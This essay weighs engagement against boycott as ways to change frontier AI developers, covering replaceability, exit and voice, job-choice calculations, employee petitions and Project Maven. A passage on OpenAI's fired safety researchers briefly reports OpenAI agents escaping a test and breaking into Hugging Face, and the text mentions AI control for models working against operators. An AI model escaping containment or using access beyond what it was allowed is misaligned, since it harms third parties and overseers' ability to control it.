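# Changing the conduct of frontier AI developers: engagement from inside or boycott from outside

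## What frontier developers depend on, and the two ways to press them

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns. Many people want these companies to behave differently, and some can influence them because they work for a developer, own its shares, buy its products or advise it.

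People who want to change a frontier developer's conduct have two broad options. Engagement means trying to change the developer while keeping a tie to it, as an employee, investor, director, adviser or outside evaluator. Withdrawal means ending such a tie, for example by resigning or selling shares, or refusing to form one, in order to press the company or to avoid helping it. A boycott is an organised refusal to buy from a company, work for it or deal with it. Conduct here means what a developer does when it trains, tests, releases, secures and sells its models and when it lobbies, as distinct from what it says about these things.

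Whether either option works depends on what the company needs and who else would provide it. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same job, supply the same money or buy the same product if you did not. If a person withholds an amount *w* of labour, money or purchases, and others make up a fraction *r* of it, the company loses *w*(1 − *r*). For example, if an engineer quits and the successor does nine-tenths as much work, the company loses a tenth of the engineer's work, plus whatever it loses while the post is empty. Much of the disagreement between advocates of engagement and withdrawal is about the size of *r*, which varies widely between resources.

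### What a developer cannot do without

Few people can lead the training of a frontier model, so companies compete to hire them. Meta began offering nine-figure deals in 2025, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*. Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) reports that in one week of June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the researchers themselves can withhold their labor, and a company cannot quickly replace the best of them. But those who leave mostly join other developers. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* describes Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025 and staffed with about 20 former OpenAI employees. By January 2026 one co-founder had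 gone back to Meta and two other senior people had gone to OpenAI. Such moves may hurt the developer that loses the researcher, but they don't hurt the industry as a whole.

Capital is much easier to find. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and raised a further $26 billion privately from chip and cloud companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index-tracking funds, which buy by formula, would take up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes an open letter against the company from some safety advocates and a protest outside its headquarters, where Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose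 resignation from Anthropic in September had caused worldwide alarm, spoke. The shares still closed 17 per cent above the offer price.

So an investor who refuses to buy is, for now, almost fully replaceable. Buying does not bring much control either, since a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors' position could change, however, because Anthropic has committed to spending far more than it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion held by the company before the listing. By the end of September, it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Unless revenue grows fast enough to cover these commitments, the company will have to raise more money from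 investors or lenders, perhaps in a worse market, and they could then ask for more in return.

Computing power, or compute, comes from far fewer sources. The research group Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratories mostly use their parent companies' machines. Epoch AI found that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for capacity belonging to SpaceX, which owns a direct rival, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

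Any of these suppliers could seriously damage a developer by refusing to serve it, but they have little reason to do so over its conduct. Several of them invest in the developer and resell its products, as well as rent it computing power. Spare supply exists in principle, since Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. There is less choice in chip manufacturing, because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, mainly by TSMC. Data centres need land, water and electricity, which gives ordinary residents leverage that they lack over other parts of the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic listed local opposition to data centres among its business risks.

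Customers can leave easily, but some bring in far more revenue than others. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, and subscriptions brought in only $789 million of that, about a sixth, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The rest came mainly from customers who pay by usage. Two of them accounted for 12 per cent of revenue each, and 47 per cent of sales went through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Many of the largest customers have no long-term contract. Revenue has since become less concentrated. In the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express reports, the top five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue and none exceeded a tenth. A few large customers could still noticeably reduce Anthropic's revenue by leaving, while one household cancelling its subscription would have almost no effect.

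Customers who joined a boycott could switch to open models, which anyone can download and run. These trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, although Anthropic kept nearly two-thirds of the spending. A boycott would also affect some developers more than others, because Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI, while Google and Meta also earn money from advertising. A boycott large enough to worry Anthropic might barely affect Google.

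Frontier developers depend on legal permission, which only governments can give. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer. This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. No resignation or boycott has taken a developer's newest product off the market overnight. Campaigners may want governments to use this power on their behalf, but governments have their own aims, which can include making a developer less restrictive. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not drop its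 rules against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Reputation is the hardest of these resources to locate because it depends on journalists, former staff, outside evaluators and the general public. A company that loses it cannot simply buy it elsewhere. It matters mostly through its effect on recruits, buyers and lawmakers. Boston 25 News notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety. This gives critics of its safety record leverage that they would not have over a company that made no such claim. Developers also share part of their reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them.

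### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for these choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm or organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to put things right, which he called voice. Exit is quick and impersonal, and managers who see customers or members leaving have to guess why. People who use voice tell managers what is wrong, but this takes effort and managers may ignore them. Withdrawal is a form of exit and engagement is a form of voice, though a person who resigns and publishes the reasons is using both.

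Economists had generally trusted exit to discipline firms. Hirschman argued that easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, tend to leave first. The Nigerian railway, one of his examples, served its customers badly despite competition from lorries. The shippers with the strongest grievances moved their goods to the road, and the railway's managers no longer had to face their most troublesome critics. The lost revenue put little pressure on the managers because the state covered the losses. A developer with more than $100 billion in the bank is in a somewhat similar position when its most safety-minded staff quit.

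Hirschman also recognised that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. On his account, the strongest critic is therefore a member who could go elsewhere but has not yet done so, and whose managers know this. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps such a person from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. But in a passage that the company blog Eco reproduces, Hirschman observed that a member who has power in an organisation, or merely "thinks he wields" it, is likely to form this attachment.

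Studies of consumers support part of the theory. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) treat complaint as part of an ongoing bargain in which customers speak up and the firm responds to keep them. Their model predicts more voice in concentrated markets, and they tested it on tweets that passengers sent to major US airlines. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo found that theory alone does not settle how competition affects complaints, but their data on local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture. Neither result transfers neatly to AI companies, because an employee who objects to a launch may be risking a career, which a passenger tweeting at an airline is not. Counts of complaints also don't show how many of them changed anything.

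### The case for each

The argument for engagement starts from access. An insider may see a model before its release, read test results that never reach the public, and object before the decision is made. Outsiders tend to hear later and in less detail, so even a correct objection can come too late. Directors and shareholders can also vote. The argument also rests on replaceability. If the company will fill a safety post anyway, a candidate decides only who holds it. A careful person who refuses the post, and so leaves it to a careless one, makes the company slightly worse and gives up inside access.

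Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, in *Exit vs. Voice*, reach a similar conclusion about investors and consumers with a formal model. In their model, some people care a little about everyone's welfare and the rest are purely selfish, while firms can be dirty or clean. When the investors who care sell shares in dirty firms, the price drops and selfish investors buy more of them. A consumer boycott likewise lowers the price of dirty firms' goods, and selfish consumers buy more. If a tenth of the population takes part, fewer than a tenth of firms turn clean. Voting works better because a shareholder with a small stake in each of many firms loses almost nothing when one of them adopts a costlier, cleaner technology. If such shareholders vote as though their own ballot will decide the matter, even a slight concern for others leads them to choose what is best for society.

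Broccardo and colleagues note two limits that matter here. Voice fails when one person holds a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook, now Meta. They also note that the model takes people's values as fixed, although exit campaigns are better than votes at changing values. For frontier developers, then, the paper provides good reason to doubt that selling shares achieves much directly, but weaker reason to hope that voting them will achieve more.

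Defenders of withdrawal argue that people who work for or invest in a frontier developer help sustain it. Employees supply labour and investors supply money. A respected safety researcher also lends respectability, which is valuable to a company that markets itself as the responsible developer. Someone who objects in meetings still provides this support, while someone who leaves withdraws it, at least to the extent that the company cannot replace it, and is freer to speak. Coxon could stand outside Anthropic's offices and call for a ban on self-improving AI systems, but a current employee who did so would probably lose their job.

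Managers can also absorb internal criticism by giving the critic a hearing, a working group or a promise about the next model while the work continues. They have fewer ways of managing someone who has left. Staying affects the critic's judgement too, both through the fondness Hirschman remarked on and through money, since the listing made thousands of Anthropic's people millionaires on paper. Critics who stay are therefore badly placed to judge how much influence they have, and they are often the only people who see it.

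Managers take a threat to leave most seriously when it comes from the researcher whose departure would hurt most, while an easily replaced employee has little leverage from inside or outside. How hard someone is to replace therefore does not settle whether they should stay or leave. For the easily replaced employee, the case for staying rests mostly on the argument that a careful person in the post is better than a less careful replacement, which holds only if the post allows some discretion.

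### Changing the company and keeping out of it

People withdraw to change how a company behaves or to avoid complicity in something they think is wrong, and they often conflate these two reasons. The first reason depends on whether withdrawing changes the company's behavior, but the second can still hold if it changes nothing.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the classic case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, could get a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, research he objects to. A colleague points out that if George refuses, someone without scruples will take the job and pursue the work more zealously. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept. Williams thought this left out something important, George's own relation to what he would be doing every day. One can side with either of them, but the argument that someone else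 will do the work answers only a person who refuses in the hope of stopping the research.

The two reasons also call for different behaviour. Someone who wants no part in the work can leave quietly at any time without making demands, while someone who wants to change it should consider timing and publicity and say what would end the pressure, because a company that will face a boycott whatever it does has no reason to give way. People who resign silently and are then disappointed that nothing changed have usually acted to avoid taking part while expecting to change the work. The reasons overlap somewhat, because an open refusal on moral grounds may shift other people's values, which is the effect that Broccardo and colleagues left out of their model.

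### Five questions for a claimed success

Campaigners like to claim victories and companies like to announce reforms, so both have reason to overstate what has changed. Five questions help to test their claims.

1. Did practice change, or only words? A new policy or public pledge is a statement about future conduct. Practice has changed when staff do something different, such as delaying a release, running a test they used to skip or giving an outsider access that nobody had before.
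2. Did the change cost the company anything? A developer may gladly promise what it already does or was about to do. Lost revenue, slower development or surrendered control suggest that it gave up something it would have preferred to keep.
3. Did the pressure cause it? A reform that follows a protest may have had other sources, such as a new law, a security incident or a plan already under way. It helps to ask whether developers that faced no such pressure made the same change, and whether the timing and details match what the critics demanded.
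4. Has anyone outside verified it? The company knows most about its own conduct and has the most to gain from a favourable account. Verification needs someone who can see the evidence, publish an unwelcome finding and keep the job afterwards.
5. Did it last? Attention fades, managers leave and competitors catch up. A change that survives a costly launch or a change of leadership counts for more than one that nobody has yet had a reason to reverse.

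The weeks after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 offer a case to test them on. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk all said within days that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These were only promises, but they were specific enough that anyone could later check whether the evaluators had arrived and what they could see.

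Some safety commitments burden developers more than others, and Anthropic made only a less burdensome one unconditionally. Altman acknowledged that monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, slow development. But Mowshowitz, reading Anthropic's share prospectus in October, concluded that the company would admit evaluators on its own and would slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

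The order of events suggests that Coxon's resignation prompted the pledges, but senators from both parties were starting to advance forms of oversight in the same days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning share sales. The pledges may therefore have had several causes, with the resignation affecting their timing. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that until the companies settle and publish the terms, independent auditing remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure. It is still unclear whether the auditing will last. Since making the promise, Anthropic has sold $81 billion of shares to investors who expect a return, and it has yet to face a launch that its embedded evaluators want to delay.

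## Deciding whether to work for a developer

Whether someone should accept a job at a frontier developer depends first on the job. Two people at the same company can have opposite effects if one protects its models from theft and the other makes the next model more powerful.

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours recommends technical safety research, some governance research, information security, and jobs writing and running a company's safety policies. Security staff protect, among other things, a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid most other jobs unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. These include most engineering work on more capable models, as well as sales, marketing,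 fundraising and human resources, which help the company grow and so build stronger models sooner.

Some jobs are worth doing even at a careless company. 80,000 Hours includes security jobs in this group but not communications jobs. Policy jobs are harder to classify because staff may help governments write useful rules, but those rules will bind their own employer. Job titles can also mislead, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety work.

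80,000 Hours has ties to the industry, which it discloses. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Who would do the job instead

80,000 Hours once used replaceability as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it apologised for having presented the idea too simply. Even if a replacement would have done half of the harm, the other half still counts against taking the job. The employer may also fail to fill the post. If it hires the runner-up, that person will probably be worse at the work. If the applicant takes the job, the runner-up will do something else, which also has effects.

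A short formula can hold all of this. Let *A* be what the applicant would contribute in the post and *R* what the runner-up would contribute in the same post. If the applicant joins, the runner-up looks for other work, perhaps in the same field, and may displace someone else there. Let *j* be the number of workers the field gains on average because the applicant entered it, and *M* the contribution of one such extra worker. Then:

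effect of taking the job = (*A* − *R*) + *j* × *M*

If *j* is zero, the field has a fixed number of jobs, and the applicant's effect is only the difference between their contribution and the runner-up's. If *j* is one and the extra worker contributes as much as the runner-up would have, *R* and *M* cancel out, and the applicant's effect is their whole contribution.

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains that supply and demand determine *j*. One more willing worker lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for better-paid fields. If a small fall in wages leads employers to add *d* jobs and *s* workers to leave, *j* equals *d*/(*d* + *s*), which is a half when *d* and *s* are equal. 80,000 Hours guessed that *j* was below a half in banking, whose workers can easily go elsewhere, and between a half and one in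 charities, whose workers strongly want to be there. It put *j* near one for an employer that hires anyone who meets a very high standard, and near zero where licences or quotas fix the number of places.

Nobody seems to have measured *j* for frontier developers, but hiring figures suggest that it is well above zero. According to data from the firm Zeki reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. A company that hires 22 people for each departure is mostly filling new posts, so a strong applicant who declines may leave it a person short. *j* could be lower for safety teams, because they attract many more applicants than they have room for.

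The table below applies the formula to invented numbers. A point is an arbitrary unit of risk removed in a year. Negative points are risk added by bringing dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to control them. *j* is one half in every column.

| | Safety researcher, small speed-up | Safety researcher, large speed-up | Capabilities engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant (*A*) | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
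| Runner-up (*R*) | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 9 = −3 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| Extra worker (*M*) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Effect of joining | 3 | −3 | −4 |

Whether the safety researcher should join depends on how much her research speeds up development for each unit of risk it removes. She should join if the speed-up does half as much harm as the research does good, and decline if it does one and a half times as much. If she would be replaced by a runner-up who would do the same kind of work, her choice has a smaller effect, but joining is still good or bad on balance as before. If the work is harmful on balance, being better at it than the runner-up is a reason to decline.

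Whether the engineer would do good by joining depends on how much a cautious person is worth on a team that builds more capable models. The table gives him one point for caution, and he would need more than five. If the company had a fixed number of posts, so that *j* was zero, anything above two would be enough. An engineer whose caution was worth three points would therefore do good by joining a company with a fixed headcount, but harm by joining one that was still expanding.

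The formula compares taking the job with working outside AI. Someone who could also join an independent safety organisation should calculate the effect of that job in the same way. The researcher in the first column should turn the developer down if the effect of the job at the safety organisation comes to four.

### What the work adds to safety and to speed

The main argument for doing safety research inside a company is access. In the early 2010s, DeepMind could offer safety researchers more money, time and prestige than a university, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Companies now also build most of the systems that need studying. 80,000 Hours lists stronger models, more computing power, better experimental tools, unpublished information and able colleagues among the advantages. An employee can also take a result to the team training the next model, while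 an outsider has to publish it and hope that the team reads it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted a job at Anthropic in November 2025, leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He said publicly that he thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building systems much smarter than people. He joined because he thought the work suited him unusually well and because he wanted to see at first hand what he had been writing about from a distance. He also thought the world was probably better with Anthropic than without it, but he didn't base his decision on this, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

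Opponents doubt that anyone can separate safety work from the product. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that techniques for inspecting and controlling models also help companies sell them, and that research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. He thinks safety researchers cannot catch up while other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. The company can also show the safety researchers' work to recruits, politicians and customers as proof that it is careful, which critics call safety-washing.

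The best example on Ellen's side is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, and it then helped turn them into popular chatbots. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field, but still guesses that much research of this kind reduces risk on balance. It acknowledges that people disagree about which research has done so.

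Some people advise engineers to refuse every job at a frontier developer, including safety jobs. They argue that no developer is on course to control a system smarter than people, that one more researcher won't change this, and that safety research gives the company an excuse to keep going. They would rather see talented people work on policy and on technical ways to enforce a halt. Carlsmith agrees that the world needs a way to restrain development, but he replies that a pause only provides time, which researchers would have to use to learn how to make these systems safe. He adds that without a pause, companies will go ahead with whatever safety methods they have.

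The two sides disagree mainly about the quantity that changed the researcher's answer in the table, which nobody has measured. It must vary widely between projects. Research that makes a model more obedient makes it easier to sell, while protecting weights from thieves probably adds little to a model's abilities. Asking whether a particular project's success would speed up the company's next product launch can therefore tell an applicant more than asking whether safety research in general is good.

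Many safety jobs exist outside the developers. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities, and the British and American governments run institutes that do similar work. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its operators, and developers later took up the idea. Outside researchers have less access, but they can say publicly that a release was dangerous. According to 80,000 Hours, government institutes struggle to recruit because they cannot match company pay. If so, the runner-up for a government post may be much weaker than the runner-up at Anthropic, and a good applicant would make more difference in government.

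### What influence the post gives

Many applicants hope to change the company as well as do the job. 80,000 Hours says this probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group Pause AI US, is much more sceptical. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she argues that one worried person cannot steer a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. In 2016, when OpenAI was small and its culture still unsettled, she favoured putting safety-minded people into it. She thinks that chance had passed by the time ChatGPT came out.

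A reader replying to Ellen argued the opposite. Because people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs, the reader said, a persuasive colleague who takes the danger seriously moves everyone a little, and managers find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose job is to worry. This is plausible, but the newcomer's beliefs shift too. Another reader pointed out under Elmore's post that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. A new employee among hundreds of settled colleagues is more likely to adopt their views than to change them.

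Formal authority is a safer basis for estimating one's influence at a developer than the hope of persuading colleagues. Someone who decides whether a model has passed a safety test, or who runs the security team, can change what the company does without having to persuade anyone. An applicant can ask which decisions they would make, who could overrule them, and whether anyone has done so before. People who join to raise the alarm in an emergency have more reason to doubt their influence, because a company worried about leaks will probably keep its most sensitive information for senior staff, and a whistleblower rarely gets a second chance.

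A job at a developer can also give someone influence after they leave. The page for current staff in 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says they have expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". It names two people who left OpenAI: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Their cases support taking a job for what it teaches, provided the employee eventually leaves, but they don't show how many others joined intending to leave and stayed.

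### What the job does to its holder's judgement

Elmore mainly argues that money and status change what people believe. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* reports that she called Carlsmith a "sellout" when he announced his move and dismissed his long explanation as a way of coping. She thinks the greatest harm is that people who work for developers, hope to do so or have friends there stop saying in public that the companies are doing something dangerous.

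The sums are large enough to affect judgement. Fortune (2024) reported pay packages of up to $10 million for experienced researchers, before Meta's much larger offers. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion shortly before its listing, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). At that price, a millionth of the company is worth $1.5 million. Developers often hand over shares in stages, so employees who leave early give some up. 80,000 Hours knows of people who stayed longer than they thought they should for this reason.

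*Reflections on Anthropic and EA* describes its writer's temptation to take such jobs. They "lose all appeal" when the writer imagines them without the extra pay or the closeness to power.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Elmore, said the claim that corruption is inevitable didn't match his impression of the people he knew. He also said that working at a developer can give someone the knowledge and standing to be heard, and that people who want jobs in AI policy have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Both writers rely on the people they happen to know.

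Staff retention figures are of little help in deciding whether to work for a developer. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Fortune (2025) reported from the same research that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* notes that Amodei refused to match Meta's highest offers, so cash cannot be the whole explanation for Anthropic's retention. But people may stay because they believe in the company or because they expect its shares to rise, and some who stay for the shares may come to believe in the company later.

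No one appears to have published a study that tracks employees' views of AI risk from before they joined. Such a study would be hard to interpret. Employees see evidence that outsiders don't, so a change of mind may mean they have learned something. The most worried also tend to resign, which would make the remaining staff look less worried even if nobody had changed their mind. For now, applicants have good general reasons to expect their views to drift somewhat, but they can't know how much.

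### Conditions to write down before joining

People may not notice when their judgement has shifted, so they do better to set their conditions before they start work. Carlsmith settled some of his in advance. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he can write freely about other things, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said that if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford both to resign and to see Anthropic's shares lose value.

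He could also have refused shares. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader wanted him in particular to refuse them because he might later need the public to see him as independent. Another point made there was that people may find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interests. An employee who keeps the shares can at least decide beforehand when to sell them.

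Conditions work best when they describe events that the employee will be able to see. "I will leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is nearly useless, because the person applying it will be the one whose idea of responsibility may have changed. The following draw on Carlsmith's terms, on 80,000 Hours' advice and on suggestions that readers made to Elmore:

- I am joining to do this particular work. If my manager moves me to work that mainly makes models more capable, I will get the decision reversed within three months or leave.
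- I will live on what an outside safety job would pay and keep a year's expenses in savings that don't depend on AI companies.
- Before signing, I will get the rules on publishing in writing, along with anything that would restrict what I can say after leaving.
- I have written down how likely I think a catastrophe is, and why. Every six months I will write a new estimate without looking at the old one, then explain any difference to a friend who doesn't work in the industry.
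- If the company shortens its safety tests to meet a launch date, I will reconsider whether to stay. If it releases a model that has failed its own safety threshold, I will resign. Two people outside the company have a copy of this.
- After 18 months I will list what has gone differently because I was there and not the runner-up. If I can't name anything, I will start looking for another job.

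## Pressing for change as an employee

Employees can press a frontier developer harder than most outsiders, because they are hard to replace and know unpublished things about its models. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that Google DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its personnel department worries about people leaving. The technology also changes so fast that a replacement may still be learning about one model when the next arrives.

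A single employee usually has little of this power. When one member of a team leaves, colleagues cover the work and train a successor, but when the whole team leaves, nobody remains to do either. Suppose a company can make up 90% of the lost work if one engineer leaves a team of ten, but only 30% if all ten leave. It loses a tenth of one engineer's output in the first case and seven engineers' output in the second, so ten times as many departures cause seventy times the loss.

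In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within days. But they were supporting their chief executive, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees who want a company to turn down revenue or slow its research have a harder task. Their colleagues may own shares that would lose value, and each employee would prefer someone else to take the risk of speaking first.

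### Objecting inside the company

Objecting internally requires the least sacrifice and works best when the employee learns of a decision early and can reach the person making it. It usually fails because managers listen politely and carry on. A DeepMind developer quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) said that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had answered questions at staff meetings with "non-answers" from the communications team. Alex Turner, a safety researcher there, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign a classified military contract. Google signed one anyway, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, and Turner left.

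Objecting can also make an employee a suspect in a later leak. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* passes on a warning from people who help whistleblowers that someone who complains internally and then leaks the same complaint is easy to identify. Companies also check how often each employee opened a leaked document, since someone agonising over whether to leak it tends to reread it.

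It can be hard to establish whether a company has punished an employee for objecting, as when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had argued inside OpenAI against new model designs that could make its systems harder to monitor. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July and broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its security staff looked through their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

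In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, but it did not say what the breach was. An Astral Codex Ten essay says the accusation of leaking is probably false but gives no evidence. Whoever is right, the remaining staff cannot tell from OpenAI's statement which conversations with outside evaluators could get them fired.

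### Collective letters and Project Maven

A collective letter spreads the risk among employees and shows managers how many people share a complaint. To work, it needs enough signatories, or senior enough ones, that managers fear resignations, bad publicity or trouble with recruiting. Otherwise managers can wait for attention to fade, and they will have a list of the critics.

The best-known success is the campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology without most of its staff knowing. After the news spread in 2018, about 4,000 of its roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

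In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms, but allowed other military work. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google removed that commitment from its website in February 2025.

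Maven has a mixed record on the five questions for a claimed success. Google did change its practice by stopping the work. The immediate cost was small, since the contract was publicly reported to be worth at least $9 million and Google's revenue that year was $137 billion, but managers had expected much larger military contracts to follow. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

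Staff pressure very probably caused the change at Google. The company agreed to a version of both demands within about two months after the letter was published, while Amazon and Microsoft went on seeking military work. Other contractors took over Maven, which let outsiders confirm that Google had left. Because Google alone decided which contracts complied with its principles, outsiders could not check whether it kept to them.

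The limits lasted less than seven years. Even before Google removed them, it had joined Amazon in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Maven never stopped, and the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The protesters kept Google out of Maven, but the Pentagon still got the system, so the protest succeeded for employees who wanted no part in the work but achieved much less for those who wanted to prevent it.

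### Later letters

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for protection for employees who speak up. Thirteen people signed it, 11 from OpenAI and two from DeepMind, and most had already left those companies. The four current OpenAI employees who signed, all anonymously, were well under 1 per cent of its staff. The letter argued that confidentiality agreements stopped the signatories from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. It asked developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff report anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and to protect employees who go public after other routes have failed.

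Companies changed some of these practices, though often for other reasons as well. In May 2024, before the letter, OpenAI promised to release former staff from non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer. The promise followed press reports that leavers could lose their shares if they refused to sign. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic added to its safety policy a channel for anonymous reports and a promise not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff raising safety concerns. DeepMind, however, had staff sign agreements in 2024 that barred them for life from criticising the company. No frontier developer is known to have accepted the request about going public.

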